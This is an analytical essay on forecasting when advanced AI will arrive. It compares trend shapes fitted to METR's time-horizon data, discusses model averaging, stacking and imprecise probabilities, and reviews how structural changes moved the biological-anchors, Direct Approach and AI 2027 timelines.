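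### What could tell the curves apart

Future measurements could help distinguish the trend shapes, but long horizons are hard to measure. On Moss's figures, a one-month horizon before March 2028 would count against the linear trend. To detect it, METR would need month-long tasks with measured human completion times, and each timing would take a skilled person a month. METR would also have to decide what counts as a month-long task. Kwa notes that most months-long work involves other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained, so it is unclear whether an AI system with a three-year horizon should get feedback from a manager along the way.

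*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by combining 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, without using human times. On this scale, frontier capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The scale can be converted fairly well to METR's horizons, which gives a doubling every 4.1 months (3.4 to 5.0). This is close to Moss's estimate but only partly independent of it, because the conversion was fitted to METR's data. The straight line also depends on the assumption that scores follow an S-curve in capability, and stretching the top of the scale would bend the line.

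Kwa also considers it a good theoretical argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete any task that people can, however long. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and the exact rate at which doublings speed up can change the results of some timeline models by decades.

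A forecaster can also look at the causes of progress. If AI systems increasingly do the research that improves them, progress should speed up. If progress comes mainly from spending on compute, it should slow when spending does. The best public evidence on this comes from inside one company.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index developed by Ho and colleagues have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before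 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

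The figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the slopes before and after one date. This comparison assumes a break, so it is not evidence that one occurred. The data might instead reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a defensible reading of the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because they kept improving quickly after the jump. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

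Smooth acceleration would be even harder to distinguish from a break. The index has recently risen about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. A quadratic with the same average rates before and after that date would stay within about 1.3 points of the broken line over the past year, and within 3.3 points before that. By October 2027, the curves would be about 11 points apart. Two of the unreleased models appear to be other versions of public models with the same dates, and dprkay notes that their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points. These differences are larger than any gap between the curves in the past year.

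The assessment is fairly good evidence against an unchanged exponential at Anthropic. It slightly favours a break over smooth acceleration during the past year, because METR thinks that causes other than AI did much to start the speed-up. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI would more likely have begun gradually, with AI as the cause from the start. If AI assistance now accounts for most of the extra speed, however, better models should add more of it, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster could therefore reasonably fit a break to the past and still give future acceleration a substantial chance.

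The evidence above comes from tasks with clear answers. In the November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay every forecast date by about 22 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, forecasts of real research work need their own growth rate, because even a curve that fits METR's tasks correctly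 would give the wrong dates for that work.

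## Averaging over models, and allowing for the models nobody wrote down

A forecaster who finds that a straight trend and a curved one both fit the record can keep both and average their forecasts. *Bayesian model averaging*, by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, describes the more common practice, in which an analyst selects one model and proceeds as if it had generated the data. The resulting forecast is overconfident because it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model.

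### Where the weights come from

Bayesian model averaging has four steps.

1. Give each model M_k a prior weight, P(M_k), before looking at the data. The weights sum to one.
2. Calculate how probable the data were under each model, averaging over the values of its constants that seemed possible beforehand. The result is the marginal likelihood, P(data | M_k) = ∫ P(data | θ, M_k) P(θ | M_k) dθ.
3. Multiply each prior weight by its marginal likelihood, then rescale the products so that they sum to one. These are the posterior weights, P(M_k | data).
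4. Average the models' forecasts using the posterior weights: P(Y | data) = Σ P(Y | M_k, data) × P(M_k | data).

With two models, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the marginal likelihoods. If the data are equally probable under both models, the ratio is 1 and the weights don't change. If the ratio is 1.2, a forecaster who began with 50% on the favored model ends with 55%, and one who began with 80% ends with 83%, so their disagreement shrinks only from 30 percentage points to 28.

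*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) applies model averaging to a higher-stakes case, the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The night before, engineers had to judge how likely the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints were to fail in the cold. The forecast was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models to the records of seal erosion and gave each a prior weight of about 17%. Three of them differ only in the formula that turns temperature into a probability. Their curves nearly coincide over the recorded temperatures, so their posterior weights were similar, at 28%, 29% and 30%. The data did reject a model in which temperature has no effect, reducing its weight to 0.5%. An earlier analysis with a single model had estimated an 88% chance of erosion in a joint at 31°F. Averaging over the six models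 gave the same estimate but raised its variance from 0.028 to 0.047.

Models that fit equally well can still get different weights, because the marginal likelihood also depends on the prior for each model's constants. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a constant whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 hardly affects the fitted model, but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten. A quadratic trend has a curvature constant that a straight line lacks. If the two trends would otherwise have equal weights, making the prior on curvature ten times wider cuts the quadratic's weight from 50% to about 9% while hardly changing its predictions.

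Moss compared trend shapes for METR's time horizons by how well they predicted left-out results, a method that is less sensitive to such priors. The comparison ended in a virtual tie, so how much weight each shape gets still depends mostly on the forecaster's prior weights.

### Weighting models by how well they predict

Stacking uses predictive performance to set the weights. The analyst predicts each observation from all the others with every model, then searches for the weights that maximise

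(1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k P(y_i | the other data, M_k) ).

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The score applies to the blend as a whole, so a model can receive weight for covering outcomes that the others miss.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The analyst has eight candidates with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none is right. Bayesian averaging converges on the closest candidate, the one with mean 3. If 15 observations happen to average 3.4, that candidate gets 82% of the weight and the one with mean 4 gets 18%. After 100 such observations, the mean-3 candidate has more than 99.9%. With enough data, stacking gives the mean-3 and mean-4 candidates weights of roughly 60% and 40%, and this blend predicts new observations better.

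Bayesian averaging is also sensitive to duplicates. If the analyst adds four more copies of the mean-4 candidate and gives every entry the same prior weight, that candidate's total weight rises from 18% to 53% without any new evidence. Duplicates don't affect stacking, because a copy makes no new blend possible. Lists of trend shapes often contain near-copies. Four of the seven shapes in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* are varieties of smooth acceleration, so a forecaster who weighted all seven equally would start with 57% on smooth acceleration. It would be just as neutral to split the weight evenly between steady and accelerating growth, then among the curves in each group.

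Averaging usually does better than picking one model. In the examples in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, it improved predictions of data not used to fit the models. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a result showing that averaging has a lower expected loss than any single model under a logarithmic score. The expected loss is calculated from the averaged forecast itself, so the result assumes that the list of models is adequate. Yao and colleagues simulated a case in which none of the candidate models was right. Bayesian averaging beat selecting a single model, but its advantage vanished as data accumulated, and stacking did better than both.

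Stacking is less helpful for trend shapes than these results suggest. If two curves predicted the past equally well, almost any blend of them scores the same, so the data hardly determine the weights. Yao and colleagues also found their approximation poor with fewer than five observations per constant. A quadratic trend with an unknown noise level has four constants, so it needs about 20 AI systems, but Ge and colleagues had 15 at the frontier. Korenblit, a data science student who commented on Moss's post, used stacking to compare a straight trend with one that bends in early 2024. The bent trend received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit described as a lean and not a clear win. Leaving out one result at a time is also a weak check on a trend, so the weights it produces may be poor for forecasting 2030.

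### A mixture of two trend shapes

Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, show what averaging does to a timeline. The linear trend has a mean of July 2032 and a 95% interval 28 months wide. The quadratic has a mean of December 2029 and an interval of 44 months. A normal distribution's 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviations are about 7.1 and 11.2 months. The means are 31 months apart, which puts each of them 15.5 months from their midpoint at the end of March 2031. With equal weights, the variance is

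(7.1² + 11.2²)/2 + 15.5² = 88 + 240 = 328 squared months.

The mixture's standard deviation is therefore 18 months, and 73% of its variance lies between the models.

Reporting "March 2031, give or take 18 months" would mislead people, because the mixture has two peaks and its mean falls in the dip between them. The end of March 2031 is about a third as likely as July 2032.

| Weight on the quadratic | Mean date | Standard deviation | Variance between models | Chance by the end of 2030 |
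|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | January 2032 | 15 months | 70% | 18% |
| 50% | March 2031 | 18 months | 73% | 44% |
| 80% | June 2030 | 16 months | 58% | 69% |

The normal approximation is rough because the quadratic's actual distribution has a longer late tail. Moss's interval for it extends 17 months before the mean and 27 months after. The ends of the mixture's 95% range are easier to find without the approximation. Nearly all of the mixture's early tail comes from the quadratic, so the early end of the range, which has 2.5% of the mixture before it, has about 5% of the quadratic before it and must be later than July 2028. Similarly, the late end must be before October 2033. Taking two standard deviations either side of the mean would give a range from spring 2028 to spring 2034, which is too wide at both ends.

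The share of variance between the models depends heavily on which models the mixture includes. Moss describes a forecaster who believes in superexponential growth and splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. The two models' mean dates for the 125-year horizon are only six months apart, so about 6% of that mixture's variance lies between the models. The saturating curve can't enter the calculation because it almost never reaches the milestone. Giving it a 10% weight would lower every probability in the last column by a tenth and make the mean date infinite. Forecasters who consider "never" possible should therefore report probabilities by date. The milestone is also vague. METR (2026) warns that its tasks do not come from a well-defined distribution, so reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.

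### Ten models of the price of oil

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the world price of oil. According to Draper, they ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Their report focused on one "reference" scenario and concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

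Averaging the ten models under the reference scenario gives an oil price of about $39 a barrel for 1986, and the spread between the models implies a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate from RAND's *Forecast Models and Policy Analysis* that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

Draper then calculated what the group could have reported in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 32% and the others less, depending on how many unusual conditions each required. The group had not estimated how wrong a model's forecast might be even if its scenario came true, so he assumed errors with a standard deviation of 25% of each forecast. The median stayed at $39, but the 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. Differences between scenarios and differences between models each contributed about 40%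 of the variance, and the assumed errors contributed the remaining 20%.

Draper argues that $13 was unlikely on this forecast but by no means out of the question, and that decision-makers who saw the forecast would have hedged more. They probably would have, since it gave a 5% chance of a price below $20. But the 1st percentile was $14, so the actual price still fell outside a 98% range. Most of the extra width was also toward high prices, which was the wrong direction. Two scenarios with a large drop in OPEC's production had a combined weight of 8% but account for more than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios. Their average prices were $82 and $121, and no scenario's average was below $29.

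Later work on oil supports combining models for ordinary forecasting. The Bank of Canada (2014) reports that combined forecasts outperform the prices implied by oil futures. Aastveit, Cross and van Dijk (2021), in *Quantifying time-varying forecast uncertainty and risk for the real price of oil*, let the weights change over time and estimate the models' biases and the dependence between models. Estimating a model's bias requires a record of its past errors, and nobody has such a record for forecasts with a 125-year horizon.

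### When the right model is not on the list

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list of candidate models, and M-open if it is not and nobody can write it down. Bayesian averaging suits the M-closed case. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for choosing by cross-validation when the list is incomplete. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a wrong model causes more trouble than a wrong prior, because the prior loses influence as data accumulate.

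For example, no weighting of Moss's four trend shapes could have represented the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian later found in the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty. METR had already tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each AI system, and these did not beat its simpler model.

Listing every possible model does not work either. Draper points out that a model of ten yes-or-no outcomes assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. Ten observations are too few to distinguish among all such models, so any workable list gives zero weight to almost all of them.

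Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a catch-all term. Let X be the event and A the proposition that the argument behind the forecast is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion provides only P(X | A), the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

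The two-shape mixture has the same problem in its tail. Under the normal approximation, the chance that the 125-year horizon has not arrived by the end of 2035 is about two in a billion, which no forecaster should believe. Giving unlisted models a weight of 10%, and assuming a 50% chance under them that the milestone has not arrived by then, raises the figure to 5%. The allowance has little effect on the middle of the distribution. If the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 20% under the unlisted models, the overall probability falls only from 44% to 41%.

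Those inputs are hard to choose. Ord and colleagues base a lower bound for the chance of a flaw on retractions, which would affect an estimated 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Trend forecasts surely fail more often than that. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not A) is even harder to choose, and Draper says there is no solution to the problem of how much probability to set aside and where to put it. Ord and colleagues reply that when a stated probability is tiny, almost any value for the missing term will raise it. They concede that this does not work for moderate probabilities, which the missing term could raise or lower. A catch-all is therefore easiest to defend as a minimum probability for the tails.

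A simpler remedy is to keep the list and widen the distribution, preferably by as much as past misses suggest. But widening doesn't move the centre, and a misplaced centre may be the main error. The oil range would have had to be more than twice as wide to reach $13, and it would then also have extended up to $65. Doubling the standard deviation of the linear forecast raises the chance that the 125-year horizon arrives before mid-December 2029 from almost zero to 1.5%, whereas the equal mixture gives 25%.

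Under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the models or their probabilities, planners often write several scenarios without weights and look for a plan that does acceptably in all of them. This avoids inventing probabilities, but readers tend to supply their own. The Energy Modeling Forum warned its readers not to treat the reference scenario as a forecast, and Draper notes that anyone who relied on it alone was in effect giving the other eleven zero weight. Even a plan that did well in all twelve scenarios might have failed when oil fell to $13 a barrel.

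### Refusing a single distribution

Some critics think that a forecaster in this position should not produce a single distribution. In forum exchanges about AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, one critic argued that a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 or 50 should keep both numbers and everything between them. The critic accepted that evidence can rule out some values, but doubted that success at forecasting ordinary events shows that anyone can estimate unprecedented ones so precisely. One of the scenario's authors agreed that nobody could determine the parameters to high precision, but defended the numerical forecast as a transparent way to communicate their reasoning.

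The critic's position is a form of imprecise probability, which represents a state of belief by a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest probability in the set. A forecaster who accepts any weight from 20% to 80% on the quadratic would put the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 at 18% to 69%. A second-order distribution over the same weights would average them into one number, which the critic rejects. Unlike a single figure of 44%, the range shows how little the data settle. But choosing the limits on the weight also requires judgement, and a lower limit of 20% is no easier to justify over 15% than a median of 40 is over one of 50.

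*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends two measures besides probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because two faces are known to be blank. The difference of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen faces.

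Lohn also combines the judgements of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remaining probability to ignorance, the chance that neither has good evidence of catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The combined belief is therefore 0.32, and the plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

The result is very different if the experts are 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.68, and they contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

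The same two percentages can thus produce a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, which supports Lohn's advice to ask experts what they mean by their percentages. Changing only the rule moves the plausibility from 4% to 32%, and Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming.

These measures do handle the catch-all term neatly. Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to each trend shape and leaves 10% unassigned. The belief that the 125-year horizon will arrive by the end of 2030 is then 39%, and the plausibility is 49%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same two figures with P(X | not A) set to 0 and to 1, so the forecaster can show the effect of the unlisted models without guessing what they predict.

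A company with a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the cloud company that can reserve factory capacity for $4 million would earn $10 million from it only if the 125-year horizon arrives by the end of 2030. If the probability of that is between 18% and 69%, the expected result of reserving is between a loss of $2.2 million and a profit of $2.9 million. A company that wants the best worst case would decline. One that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would reserve, because it could miss an expected profit of $2.9 million by declining but lose at most an expected $2.2 million by reserving. A company that used the averaged 44% would also reserve, for an expected profit of $0.4 million.

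*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Draper quotes the statistician George Barnard, who thought people have to decide as if they had covered all the possibilities, while staying open to evidence that they had not. A forecaster using the two-shape mixture could follow this advice by naming such evidence in advance. If a one-month horizon is reliably measured before March 2027, or has still not been by the middle of 2029, that would fall outside Moss's 95% intervals for both trends and suggest that both models are wrong.

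## How much a change of structure moves a timeline

Most published timelines come from one large model rather than an average of several. The model's constants vary from run to run but its equations stay the same, so the published range leaves out most of the structural uncertainty. Changing an equation and rerunning the model gives an idea of how much is missing, and both critics and forecasters have done this for several well-known timelines.

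### Brains and scaling laws

In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, known as biological anchors, weighted several hypotheses about the training compute required, based on comparisons with the human brain and biological processes. It counted better algorithms as extra compute, giving a total known as effective compute. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the report's median was 2050.

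Cotra's weights expressed uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI would require. Under every hypothesis, transformative AI arrived when effective compute passed a threshold, and AI systems did not speed up the research leading to it. Later models added this feedback from AI to research. Davidson's originally gave 2040, but with updated inputs it gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than expected. Cotra's expectations have also changed. In her forecasts for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year.

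Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from February 2023, keeps the compute threshold but uses an imitation test instead of a comparison with brains. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the test as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. If the judge would need more than about one paper's worth of text to be 90% sure, the model counts as good enough at science to be transformative.

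A scaling law links this test to compute. It describes how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as training compute grows. The amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value also measures how much evidence each piece of text gives an ideal judge. If that excess falls to a tenth, the judge needs ten times as much text. Real judges are slower than ideal ones, by a factor that Epoch AI estimated at between 6.6 and 433. After adding projections of spending, chips and algorithms, Epoch AI estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

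The forecast depends heavily on the length of the test. If a developer balances model size and training data optimally, excess loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), where a and b are the fitted exponents for size and data. DeepMind's estimates of 0.34 and 0.28 give a power of −0.15, so a test ten times as long, which requires a tenth of the excess loss, takes about three million times the compute. When Convergence Analysis lengthened the test from one paper to ten, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. When it assumed that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones, the median became 2076.

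The Direct Approach's median is nearly two decades earlier than Cotra's. The longer test alone more than closes this gap, so the gap is hard to credit to replacing a loose analogy with measured data. A second version of Epoch AI's model, in a Python notebook that seems to use different values for the judge and the test, has a median of 2054. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch AI's corrected scaling law into the notebook, the median became 2044. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from where each model puts the compute threshold, which in both cases depends heavily on judgement. Both models assume that a single threshold determines the date, so comparing their medians cannot test that assumption.

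### The AI 2027 model, step by step

The forecasters behind AI 2027 started from a benchmark trend instead. They wanted to date the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The simpler of their two models, published in April 2025, had these steps:

1. Start from METR's 80% time horizon, set at exactly 15 minutes.
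2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland's central value was ten years, and his co-forecaster's was six weeks.
3. Draw a doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months.
4. Draw a trend shape. Superexponential growth had 40% to 45% of the weight, exponential growth about the same, and slower growth most of the rest.
5. Calculate how long the trend takes to reach the required horizon, and add some months for the AI to become cheap and fast.
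6. Shorten the total to allow for AI's growing help with research, then repeat the whole procedure many times.

In the superexponential option, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

However large n is, this never exceeds 10T, which is 45 months when T is 4.5. The table shows the result for Lifland's ten-year requirement, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and ignoring the help from AI.

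| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential trend | Superexponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

One critic reran the published code with different starting horizons and concluded that they hardly mattered. The critic thought the superexponential runs determined the results from the 5th percentile to the 50th. The arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose 45% of the runs arrive in a window that barely depends on the starting horizon, and the rest arrive later. Every percentile up to the 45th then lies in that window. Reaching the median takes another 5 points from the remaining 55%, so the median falls where about 9% of those slower runs have arrived.

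Lifland replied that the medians in the critic's graph ran from 2027 to 2035, which he considered very different results. He thought it reasonable for the early percentiles to be similar if the trend might be superexponential, and he expected growth in compute and research staff to slow around 2029 anyway. Both sides had a point, because they were looking at different parts of the distribution. In one test, a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds moved the median to 2035 but left the most likely date in mid-2026.

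Lifland later agreed that the results for very short starting horizons were probably wrong. He said he would have given fast superexponential growth a much lower chance if AI systems had been that weak, so his settings implicitly depended on the current horizon. This is a fair defence of a forecast made in 2025, but it also means that new measurements could change the model's forecast only slightly unless someone revised the settings by hand. Doubling the starting horizon brings the exponential date forward by 4.5 months and the superexponential date forward by less than a month.

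### A physicist reads the code

A computational physicist then published a much longer critique. The 10% reduction per doubling was among the most influential numbers in the model, but it had no uncertainty range and little justification. The alternative trend shapes were also less distinct than their names implied, because the allowance for AI's help with research applied to all of them and made even the "exponential" runs accelerate.

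The most damaging test applied the formula for AI's help to past years. The formula implied that research ran at about 0.6 times the baseline speed in 2022, compared with 1.1 times in 2025. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% since 2022. The formula gives speeds of 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman coder makes research just 1.17 times as fast. This objection is hard to dismiss because it relies on the forecasters' own numbers.

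The forecasters' preferred model first estimated when AI would match the best human score, 1.5, on a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. To extrapolate the scores, they fitted an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but the ceilings they tried, from 1.75 to 2.25, were all above the best human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached that score. The simulation took the date from the forecasters' own estimates, which they said the curve had informed, and not directly from the curve.

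Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid the physicist $500 for finding the mistakes and promised to correct them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that any forecast covering all the relevant factors has to include intuitive estimates. At first they doubted that the critique would change their overall median much, but later thought it might.

The physicist wanted a model to have either a strong conceptual basis or a good match with past data before anyone based important decisions on it. The forecasters responded by asking for a better model. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of a better model is no reason to trust the available one, or to assume that its range is wide enough if its equations are doubtful.

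### A shift of three to five years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Compute and human labour are explicit inputs that grow at changing rates. In the model, software improvements become harder to find, and a shortage of compute for experiments can slow progress even when coding takes little effort.

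With median parameters, the earlier time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031 to four changes.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before a superhuman coder exists | about 2 years later |
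| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year later |

The first change corrected an assumption that the old model's makers had not noticed. In that model, if AI permanently doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though new ideas never became harder to find. The model also overestimated how much AI would help along the way, partly because of a programming error.

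The dates from the old model's two trend shapes were 20 months apart. Rewriting the equations moved the date 39 months past the later one and 59 months past the earlier one, two to three times the gap between them. The new model gives a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old model. The old model could produce dates as late as 2031. For example, an exponential trend with no help from AI takes 73 months to reach the ten-year horizon, but such runs were too rare to affect the median much.

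Lifland had already allowed for errors of this kind by setting his personal median at 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the preferred version of the old model. The correction was in the right direction but too small, judged by the new model. In December 2025 he made another correction, this time for the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

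The new model is still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a wider range of values for how quickly doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### Back to 2027

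The next revision, in April 2026, changed the inputs but kept most of the equations. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes both changes mainly to faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

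In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their dependence on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the date would be September 2027. Current uplift is hard to measure, but uncertainty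 about it moves the date by less than three years, compared with 21 years for the time-horizon parameter.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, because the forecasters mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. But the methods differ only in how they set the requirement for an automated coder. They use the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for research progress, so an error in any of these would affect all three dates.

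The forecasters also compare real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put the pace of the quantitative measures at 65% of the scenario's, and the forecasters later revised this to about 75%. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached full coding automation 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, this would take 2.3 years and happen in mid-2027. The calculation changes only the scenario's speed, so it cannot account for an obstacle that the scenario left out.

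The dates moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They had not expected such a large speedup so soon, and calculated that it was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace human researchers as well as coders, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

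The forecasts have thus returned to the year in which the scenario was set. The April 2025 equations were still flawed, since they ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. But METR's estimate concerns how much AI helps before it can replace human coders, which was behind the largest part of the five-year revision. The forecasters were probably right to correct the formula, but their value for 2026 may still be too low.

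### Changing one equation, or removing several

The most direct structural test is to change one equation, keep the rest fixed and record how far the date moves. When the equations interact, the result depends on the others. In the earlier table, switching from exponential to superexponential growth brings the date forward by 36 months. If AI made research twice as fast throughout, all the waits would halve and the same switch would bring the date forward by only 18 months. A breakdown like the one for the five-year shift can therefore depend on the order in which the modeller makes the changes.

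Removing a mechanism altogether can show whether a model needs it. When the physicist removed AI's help with research from the preferred AI 2027 model, Lifland's median date became four years later, so that forecast depended heavily on a poorly supported formula. METR went further and built a new model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It has no time horizon and no separate research taste, and AI never automates quite all of the research. Its main equation is

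dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is one half, each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The share f follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S.

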